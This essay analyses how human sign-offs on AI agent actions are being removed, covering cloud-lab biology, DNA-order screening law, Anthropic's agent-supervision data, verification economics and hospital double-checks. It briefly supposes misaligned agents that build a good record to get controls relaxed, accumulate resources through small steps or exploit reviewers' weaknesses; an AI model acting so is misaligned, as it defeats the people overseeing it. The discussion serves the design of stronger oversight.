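*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, which OpenAI published on 5 February 2026, describes an experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Massachusetts biotechnology company. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube with machinery taken from cells, rather than in living cells. The ingredients are expensive, and finding a good mixture takes many attempts. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and had the model look for a cheaper recipe for a harmless glowing protein that researchers use as a standard test.

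GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments. The robots measured out the liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature and recorded how brightly each one glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, formed new hypotheses and designed the next batch. R&D World reports that this loop ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. SynBioBeta reports that the ingredients cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The amount of protein in each litre rose by 27 per cent.

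According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, people still did the physical work of preparing reagents and other supplies and loading and unloading the equipment. Software checked that GPT-5 had specified each experiment properly. This check catches badly formed requests, much as the three-way match catches wrong invoices, but it doesn't assess whether the experiment is a good idea.

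The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant, and the work covered only one protein in one kind of reaction. Improving a recipe also suits automation well, because each attempt yields a number and a failed one wastes only a few drops of liquid. Much laboratory work still involves handling that robots do badly. But the experiment is good evidence that useful biology can get done without a person approving, or even understanding, each step. At 200 experiments a day, a scientist working eight hours would have had less than two and a half minutes to approve each one.

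The people who load the robots keep some power to refuse, because a robot can mix only what somebody has put in it, and they could question an unfamiliar ingredient. But staff who serve many clients probably know less about any one project than a technician who works beside the scientist in charge. A cloud laboratory could make up for this by approving a list of materials for each project and requiring a person to approve any addition. GPT-5 could then have run its 36,000 experiments without interruption, as long as it used materials on the list.

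Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can do the computer work that comes before an order. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that seven agents could complete at least the first steps of using specialised biology software. Another RAND evaluation, by Brady, Lee and colleagues (2026), states its finding in its title, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*. Neither study measured how often a supplier's checks would stop an agent, but they suggest that a shortage of expertise at the design stage will be less of a barrier than it used to be, so protection will depend more on the supplier and the laboratory.

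### What the rules require at the end of 2026

| | Do the rules require screening? | Must a person review orders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | For buyers with federal life-sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 | Not among the main duties |
| United Kingdom | No, but the government has issued guidance | No legal duty |
| European Union | No, but a proposed law would require it | No legal duty |

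The US policy dates from 5 November 2026 and will require anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from suppliers on an approved list. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers that want to join the list must send orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

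This is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaces. Under the old rules, suppliers largely certified their own compliance. They could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). NIST will now set standards and test both screening services and suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

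The main duties that CITI Program and NTI list don't include having a person look at an order. Suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve, which implies that they try to resolve them first, but an AI model could do this. Under the policy, the screening service also sends flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Someone outside both companies could then notice a pattern, provided the agency has staff to read the reports.

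The policy will probably create work for people in the short run. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to add heavily to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

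The policy depends on federal funding, so it doesn't bind privately funded buyers. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier.

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) asks suppliers to check sequences and customers, but following it is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering legislation. One option would require companies to verify that their customers are legitimate and report suspicious requests to the authorities.

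The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which was still under negotiation when RAND published its analysis. In RAND's outline of how the law might work, suppliers would check customers, screen sequences, keep records and promptly report suspicious orders, but the outline doesn't specify that people must do any of this.

How much of the market a rule covers seems to matter most. In RAND's model, a law covering the whole EU would stop 35 per cent (range 23 to 49) of deliberate attacks that current screening does not, a condition attached to EU research funding would stop 6 per cent, and voluntary guidance 1 per cent. These figures rest on expert guesses about rare events, and the attackers in the model are human. RAND still finds that mandatory screening would be worth about six times its cost, largely because even a small reduction in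 the chance of a pandemic is worth so much, and because screening would also prevent accidents. RAND counts among those accidents orders for the wrong sequence that an AI system has generated by mistake.

The American policy is closer to the funding condition than to the full mandate, though the comparison is loose. Large suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers and may find it simpler to screen everyone. Five companies, all IGSC members, account for 45 to 50 per cent of the world gene-synthesis market by revenue. The consortium's claim that its members cover 80 per cent dates from 2009, and nobody has verified it.

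Screening is therefore becoming more common, but the rules let suppliers decide how much of it people do. To keep a person involved, legislators could require human review only for flagged orders. By RAND's figures, this would cost at most about €4 per order, and careful suppliers already spend much of that. One objection is that a rule written for today's software might force suppliers to keep a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the AI that would replace them. Legislators could address this by letting software refuse orders on its own but requiring a person to approve the release of any order it flags.

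## Which sign-offs are being removed first, and why

Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with an automated reviewer in about seven months, while several large US banks still refuse to let outside agents move customers' money. The table compares the six kinds of sign-off on features that might explain such differences.

| Sign-off | How often people are asked | How often they refuse | Can the action be undone? | Cost of delay | Who bears the loss | Does the law require a person? | Position at the end of 2026 |
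| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts | Dozens or hundreds of times a day | 3% | Usually | The agent sits idle | Mostly the user or employer | No | Replaced by an automated reviewer |
| Code review | Up to several times a day | 16–32% of changes not merged | Easily before release, less so after | Finished work piles up | The company and whoever runs the code | Rarely | Weakened; some teams use an automated reviewer |
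| Live infrastructure | Up to hundreds of times a day in a large organisation | Under 10% of major changes | Often, but deleted data may be lost | Longer outages, larger batches | The operator and its customers | In a few sectors | Standing authorisation for routine changes; kept for risky ones; restored at AWS |
| Payments | For most online payments | No good figures | Card payments often, transfers seldom | Missed purchases, late bills | Bank or customer; disputed for agents | In the EU, for most consumer payments | Kept for transfers at large US banks; standing authorisation under AP2 |
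| Company purchasing | For most orders that aren't routine | No good figures | Usually, until delivery | Late supplies | The company | No, but listed US companies need controls | Standing authorisation for some routine goods; otherwise mostly kept |
| DNA orders | For 0.5–4% of orders | 1–5% of orders reviewed | Until the supplier ships | Days of research | The laboratory, the supplier and possibly the public | No | Kept for flagged orders, with AI doing more of the checking |

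The refusal figures measure different things. The code review figure comes from two samples of pull requests and includes changes that maintainers simply didn't want. The infrastructure figure comes from change boards at British financial firms, and the DNA figures are forecasts by compliance staff at screening companies.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the few studies of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic couldn't link the API calls into sessions, so it had Claude estimate separately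 for each call how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work Claude does before it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

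That may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People that keen on the product may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

Interruptions are also a poor substitute for a sign-off. Users' most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Few seem to have been looking for danger. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, when a bad edit can still be fixed but an email to a customer may already have been sent.

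The API figures look more reassuring. About 73 per cent of tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The estimates also miss any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see. But a person can be "involved" merely by giving instructions, so the 73 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many of these actions needed anyone's approval.

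Supervision can also loosen without any improvement in the agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

### Newer figures and other companies' agents

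The February study covers one company's products, and its data end early in 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with data up to April. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Each user prompt led to about ten actions. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent in seven months, so agents are doing more of the work in which a mistake can affect a live system.

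Agents from other companies are gaining the ability to act too. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Most of the tools that act did medium-stakes jobs such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. The download figures don't show whether an agent used a tool or whether a person approved what it did.

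Users can watch an agent and step in only if the product allows it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents from many developers, and 20 of them have a documented way to be paused or stopped. Two of the five agents that operate a web browser give users no easy way to intervene before the agent finishes. Browser agents can use the same shopping and banking sites as people, so their users may have the least control over some of the actions that are hardest to reverse.

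A company may also keep requiring a sign-off after it has stopped working as a check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. "Kept" in the table therefore means only that somebody still has to click. To see whether approvers are reviewing proposals, a company could measure how long they take and how often they edit or refuse one. It could also insert faulty proposals, with software to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the approvers notice.

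### Whether the removals follow a pattern

Companies are likely to drop a sign-off early if it comes up constantly, is almost never refused, and covers an action they can undo. They are likely to be slower to drop one if the law requires it or they would have to pay for a mistake. Permission prompts met all three conditions for early removal, and companies dropped them first. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, and nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a bad one. Large US banks still require a person to approve them.

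The other cases fit less well with the idea that approval steps are removed first where people rarely refuse requests. Change boards refuse very little and cause a lot of delay, and DORA's researchers have criticised them since 2018, yet many remain. Code reviewers turn down far more than people answering permission prompts do, but teams at OpenAI and Anthropic have cut human review because agents write more code than people can read. The volume of requests seems to matter more than how often people refuse them.

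Two other explanations have little to do with the sign-offs themselves. Software developers adopted agents first, so approvals in software development were the first that could be removed. Anthropic could also change the default for its users with one decision, while thousands of companies would each have to rewrite their purchasing rules. With only six cases and this many possible causes, we could find an explanation for almost any order of removal.

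Comparisons within each case are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without human approval. Walmart's software agrees terms for cheap, frequently bought goods, AP2 lets an agent spend up to a limit, and most DNA orders never reach a human expert. People still decide the exceptions. So automation is spreading through all six kinds of sign-off at the same time, though at different speeds, starting with routine decisions. If this is right, small purchases and repairs of familiar faults will lose their human approvers well before flagged DNA orders do.

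Companies sometimes bring human approval back. After the accidents with agents, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and Railway reserved one command for humans. In both cases the damage was obvious within hours. An AI quietly gathering resources would cause no such outage, so companies would not have the same reason to restore human approval.

### Small steps that add up

Even rare irreversible actions accumulate, so the 0.8 per cent figure is weak support for a company's belief that it can keep control of everything important while removing sign-offs only from actions it can undo. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If 0.8 per cent of those actions were irreversible, independently of one another, about 27 per cent of such sessions would contain at least one. The true share is probably different, because the 0.8 per cent comes from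 API traffic and irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

A series of steps can also be irreversible even if each step could be reversed on its own. Lasse Collin could have reverted any of the harmless improvements that Jia Tan made to XZ Utils, but together they earned Tan the power to release a backdoor. A company can cancel a rented server at any time, but that won't retrieve data that someone has already copied from it. A company that hands one task a week to an agent can take back any single task only while it still has people who know how to do it.

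Anthropic judged each tool call in isolation, so its study can't show how often this happens. An approver who sees one request at a time has the same difficulty.

Older financial controls deal with the problem by counting totals. Auditors look for large purchases split into orders below the approval limit, and US law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the report that banks must file above $10,000. A company could likewise require a person's approval each time an agent's total computing capacity doubled, provided someone can see that total. Growth from one server to a thousand would then need about ten approvals, however small the individual orders were.

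### Why a firm can gain by not checking

Competition gives firms a reason to remove even sign-offs that are worth having. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the choice with two costs for each task. The cost of automating task *i* is

c_A = i / K,

where *i* also measures how hard the task is to automate and K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. The cost of having a person verify the result is

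c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show itself, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A firm automates the task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to check the result if c_H is below its budget for verification, B.

The paper calls work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". The zone grows as computing power increases, because more computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't help a person check the result. A software bug that crashes a program at once is noticed quickly, but a hidden backdoor may go unnoticed for several years, which makes a proper check expensive where a misaligned AI could do the most harm.

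The zone also grows if experience (S) declines. If w is 100, t is 3 and S is 5, in arbitrary units, checking costs 60, and a firm with a budget of 80 will pay for it. If S falls to 3, checking costs 100 and the firm stops. Catalini and colleagues expect S to fall because agents are taking over the routine tasks through which juniors learned to judge work. Experts also help to replace themselves, since their corrections can become training data for the next system.

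How much a company spends on checking depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. Suppose human review costs a company $1 million a year and removes a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster that would cost society $1 billion. The review is worth $10 million a year to society. But if the company would lose only $50 million in the disaster, perhaps because it would go bankrupt, the review is worth just $500,000 a year to the company, and dropping it is profitable. Keeping the review would make financial sense for the company only if its own share of the loss exceeded $100 million. A competitor that has already dropped review can also charge less.

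Catalini and colleagues call the harm that firms leave to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and write its size as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people can affordably verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.9 and s is 0.6, then 4 per cent of the agents' work uses up resources without serving anyone's purpose. If the amount of work grows tenfold and the other values stay the same, so does the harm.

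Firms will be tempted to have AI do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. But an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. The paper models this danger with a penalty that makes agents drift from human intentions much faster when AI verifies AI.

The paper assumes the size of that penalty and does not measure it. Auto mode's success against blatantly dangerous commands doesn't establish the size either, because that test involved no misaligned agent.

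The February study does loosely support one prediction of the model. If the effort of checking decides what people check, they should supervise difficult work less than easy work, even when the difficult work is riskier. Anthropic found human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic similarly explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. So the sign-offs that disappear early will include some on work that is merely hard to check, as well as those on harmless work.

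Liability, by contrast, encourages firms to keep sign-offs, because a firm that has to pay for more of the damage has reason to spend more on prevention. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, warranties and insurance for this reason. The banks' behaviour fits the theory quite well, since they blocked outside agents while liability was unsettled. If their new contracts hold up, the banks will have less reason to keep a person involved.

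### The EU AI Act

Few laws require a person to approve anything an AI agent does. The best-known rule on human oversight, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and that oversight measures must be proportionate to its risk and autonomy.

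A person can override a system without approving its actions in advance, so a company could comply by providing a stop button and someone competent to press it. The Act requires something closer to a sign-off only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. In those cases, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

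The rule doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

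Even then, Article 14 will affect little of what the table covers. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not writing code, buying supplies or ordering DNA. It does include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but the amendment's preamble excludes systems meant only for purposes such as automation, efficiency or optimising performance. An agent that tunes a power network to save money might fall outside the rule, even though its mistakes could cut off people's electricity.

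Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, but the poor performance of its 1,053 testers also supports the argument. The argument is much weaker against a rule limited to irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8 per cent of actions, such a rule would interrupt an agent about once in every 125 actions, which might be rare enough for people to read what they approve. Someone would still have to decide which actions count as irreversible, and the agent's own model would be a bad choice.

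### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does more than the AI Act to keep people involved in company purchasing and payments, although Congress passed it in 2002 to combat accounting fraud. Under section 404, management at companies listed in the United States must assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

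These obligations give executives a strong reason to keep separation of duties, but they don't require a person to approve each transaction. A related US law from 1977 requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A general authorisation is a standing one, so an agent that buys within set limits could comply. The Act also focuses on errors large enough to mislead investors. An unnecessary $400,000 order for servers would be far too small to matter in the accounts of a company with billions in revenue, if the company recorded it correctly.

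US auditing standards even favour some automation. Because a fully automated control isn't subject to human lapses, they let an auditor rely on an earlier test of it if the program hasn't changed. This suits a three-way match that runs on fixed rules much better than an AI reviewer, because a language model can give different answers to similar requests and its developer may update it several times a year. The Act therefore probably does little to stop a company from replacing a clerk with ordinary software, but it gives the company a reason to hesitate before letting an AI model decide.

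## What is lost when a sign-off goes, and what could replace it

A company that replaces its approvers with software may lose very little protection. Professional testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, DORA found no sign that approval by people outside a team prevents failures, and some British change boards rejected no changes for a year.

All of this evidence comes from computing, where reviewers are often in a hurry and many mistakes are easy to undo. People might check more carefully when an error could kill someone, and researchers in hospitals have studied whether they do.

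### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it worked on wards. Westbrook, a professor of health systems research in Australia, wants hospitals to stop requiring the double check.

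Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The team recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know about the checks compared what each child received with the medical records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, so a second nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the drug without hearing the first nurse's answers. The nurses did this for 36 of those doses, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent, one nurse told the other at least one detail that they should have checked separately. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one.

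That doesn't rule out a modest benefit. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and conditions, the team estimated that a double-check lowered the odds of an error by 11 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase.

For another 1,577 doses, mostly of less dangerous medicines, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses when they asked and 37 when they didn't. Hardly any of these checks were independent either. Perhaps colleagues look more closely when a nurse is unsure about a dose, but the checks weren't assigned at random, so the difference may have another cause. A company could encourage its AI agents to ask for help in the same way, but a misaligned agent would not ask.

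*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports 41 simulations with 82 nurses that tested what a properly independent check can do. Each pair of nurses did both single checking and independent double checking, in random order, on sets of medicines that contained planted errors. The last column below gives the share of errors a pair would catch if each nurse caught as many as a nurse working alone and they missed errors independently.

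| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by a pair | Expected from an independent pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse improved detection by about half as much as would be expected if the two checked independently. Experienced nurses came close to the expected improvement, but less experienced nurses did no better in pairs than alone. Their detection rate was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, and it is much like the shirking Sagan warned about at nuclear sites.

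Even a single nurse caught about two-thirds of the errors, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The nurses were doing their own job and compared a short list of items against a chart that gave the right answers, whereas the testers had to work out what an unfamiliar command would do. People can evidently check well if the task is clear and they have the information they need. The nurses probably also paid more attention in a two-hour simulation than they would on a busy ward.

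Some safety specialists still defend double-checking. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2018 simulation in which every pair noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of nurses checking alone, but only 33 per cent of pairs noticed a dosing error, compared with 9 per cent of single nurses. The wider evidence is inconclusive, because the thirteen studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) varied considerably in quality.

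An American intensive-care unit for children dropped its sign-off requirement. Over 40 months and 37,968 high-risk doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. The error count relied on staff reports, so it would have missed any mistake that nobody noticed. The death count didn't rely on staff noticing mistakes, but deaths have so many causes that a small effect would be hard to detect.

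*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a completed record of a check doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently or attentively. The same is true of two signatures on an invoice, so an auditor assessing whether a company has separation of duties has to find out what the second signer looked at.

### What a catch rate leaves out

These hospital studies measure how often people notice an honest mistake. An approver may also do things that such a rate doesn't count.

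People can report problems as well as refuse requests, and there is good evidence that reporting matters. Employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds in the ACFE survey, and a colleague with no power of approval stopped Project Vend's illegal onion contract. These people needed to see the work but not sign it, so a company that stops requiring a clerk's signature but still has the clerk read the orders keeps most of this benefit.

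Chance discoveries depend on people in the same way. Andres Freund's discovery of the XZ backdoor shows that they happen, though not how often.

Delay helped other banks stop most of the Bangladesh Bank theft, but it also held up attempts to recover the rest of the money.

The claim that people supply judgement free of an AI's weaknesses still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Project Vend offers some evidence that an AI reviewer would share those weaknesses, because an AI manager often repeated the judgement of a shopkeeper built on the same model. But the testers in Anthropic's study added only six catches to the 937 made by auto mode. Neither experiment involved an AI trying to exploit its reviewer's weaknesses.

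People also seem likely to take more care over decisions they will have to answer for. The nurses offer some support for this, since the less experienced ones did better when nobody else shared the responsibility. This favours having one clearly responsible approver over several who share the responsibility. But holding an approver responsible may not make a request any safer if they can't understand it.

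### How overseeing automation can erode oversight

A company can keep its approvers and still lose their ability to judge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that are too difficult to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operators' skills have faded from lack of use, and handling a fault takes more skill than normal running does. They also lack a sense of what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in up to half an hour before a shift to get it.

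Watching the machine is no easier than taking over from it. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

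The problem grows over time because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned the process by running it themselves, but their successors can't learn it that way. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. Strauch, in a much later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged these problems still unresolved.

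Much of Bainbridge's argument is inferred from a modest number of studies of control rooms and cockpits, and not all of it applies to developers approving an agent's actions. A permission prompt requires an answer, so a developer doesn't have to watch a quiet screen for something to happen. But the concern that people lose skills they don't use applies directly. A developer who has let agents write all her code for two years will find it harder to see why a change to the login system is odd.

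Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence is weaker than this claim. The most relevant evidence comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence includes early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is less directly relevant, and developers' own accounts of how dull their work has become.

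Mitchell and colleagues don't describe any study that followed the same reviewers for months to see whether they became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, which looks more like fatigue than lost skill. The difference matters to a company because reviewers can recover from fatigue with a break but need months to rebuild a lost skill.

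The most original concern Mitchell and colleagues raise is a feedback loop. Companies often train AI models on people's reactions. If they count approvals as evidence of success, training will reward the confident summaries and simplified plans that tired approvers accept. The model would then become better at getting approval without anyone, including the model, having intended it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility. The research they cite, in which people trusted and preferred models that flattered them, makes it plausible, but nobody has shown it happening with agents' requests for approval.

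They also answer three objections. One is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a long plan is already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Programmers, for example, may learn which of an agent's habits to distrust.

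Better explanations and logs seem to be only a partial solution. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these could help, but point out that few people study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that a better screen doesn't help someone on their fiftieth approval of the day. The hospital results support this view, since a detailed written policy did not get nurses to check independently.

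The last objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could reward the wrong things. A critic could answer that developers have other ways to train a model. A stronger reply is that a company would need some way to tell that its AI was aligned before the company stopped checking the AI's work.

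### Replacements and what each restores

Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. In guidance published in July, they acknowledged that people can't approve every step of a long task and recommended requiring human decisions at defined points. Companies should choose those points according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and use monitoring, batch review and AI assistance in between. They could relax the requirements as an agent proved reliable. This approach suits agents that malfunction or are compromised by an attack. The guidance expressly excludes agents that work as built but pursue misaligned goals, and such an agent could deliberately build a good record to get the requirements relaxed.

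The table compares five replacements by how much of a human approver's contribution each could restore.

| Replacement | Refusing or reporting | Independent judgement | Time to notice a problem | Someone answerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves the plan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed delay before irreversible actions | Only if someone is watching | No | Yes | No |
| Spending and rate limits | Refuses anything over the limit | Only about amounts | Yes | Whoever set the limit |
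| AI reviewer from another developer | Yes, if someone reads its reports | Partly | No | No |
| Random human audits | Reports afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |

Approving a plan instead of each step gives a person fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. The habit that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed is dangerous here, because an approved plan gives no protection if the agent departs from it. Ordinary software could enforce the plan, as AP2 does when it ties a payment to the basket the shopper saw. That works only if the plan lists things software can check, such as which systems the agent may change and how much it may spend. If the work is easy to undo, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a batch and then showing a reviewer all the changes together.

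Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that human institutions have survived contradictory aims and bad decisions partly because everything happened slowly, and that advanced AI will remove this margin of error. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other within milliseconds helped cause a brief collapse in share prices. They recommend preserving friction "where friction is functional", for instance by requiring delays or several approvals before an AI-driven decision with large or irreversible consequences.

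This argument draws on history and complex systems, and it includes no test of any particular delay and no way to tell functional friction from the ordinary kind. One way would be to apply the rule from physical security that a delay helps only if somebody might detect a problem in time to stop it. By that standard, Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion is functional.

Enforcing spending and rate limits requires no judgement, so an AI cannot get past them by persuasion. They also restore a constraint that human slowness used to impose, since a purchasing clerk could place only so many orders in a day and an agent can place thousands. With a limit of ten new servers a week, an agent would need almost two years to get a thousand. The limit works only if it covers every account the agent can use and is set by someone other than the agent.

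An AI reviewer from a different developer is the cheapest way to reduce shared blind spots. It may not remove them, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. A company could check by giving both reviewers the same harmful requests and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. The test would cover only the weaknesses the company had thought to look for.

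Random audits let people examine a few actions closely instead of glancing at all of them. Suppose auditors examine 5 per cent of an agent's actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they examine. They would discover a plan with a single harmful step only 2.5 per cent of the time, but one with forty such steps about 64 per cent of the time. A bored reviewer who looked at everything and caught 5 per cent of the harmful actions would do better, discovering the first plan 5 per cent of the time and the second about 87 per cent. The advantage of audits therefore has to come from auditors catching what a hurried reader would never see, for example by tracing one odd purchase back through the whole job. Audits also can't prevent an irreversible action, although an AI that expected an audit might decide not to try.

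Mitchell and colleagues would also test the reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work. Anyone who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Losing that trust is a problem for a pilot who needs the autopilot, but a little extra distrust may be healthy in someone whose job is to refuse bad requests. Mitchell and colleagues name other risks, including that managers could use the results to judge staff, who would then focus on passing the tests.

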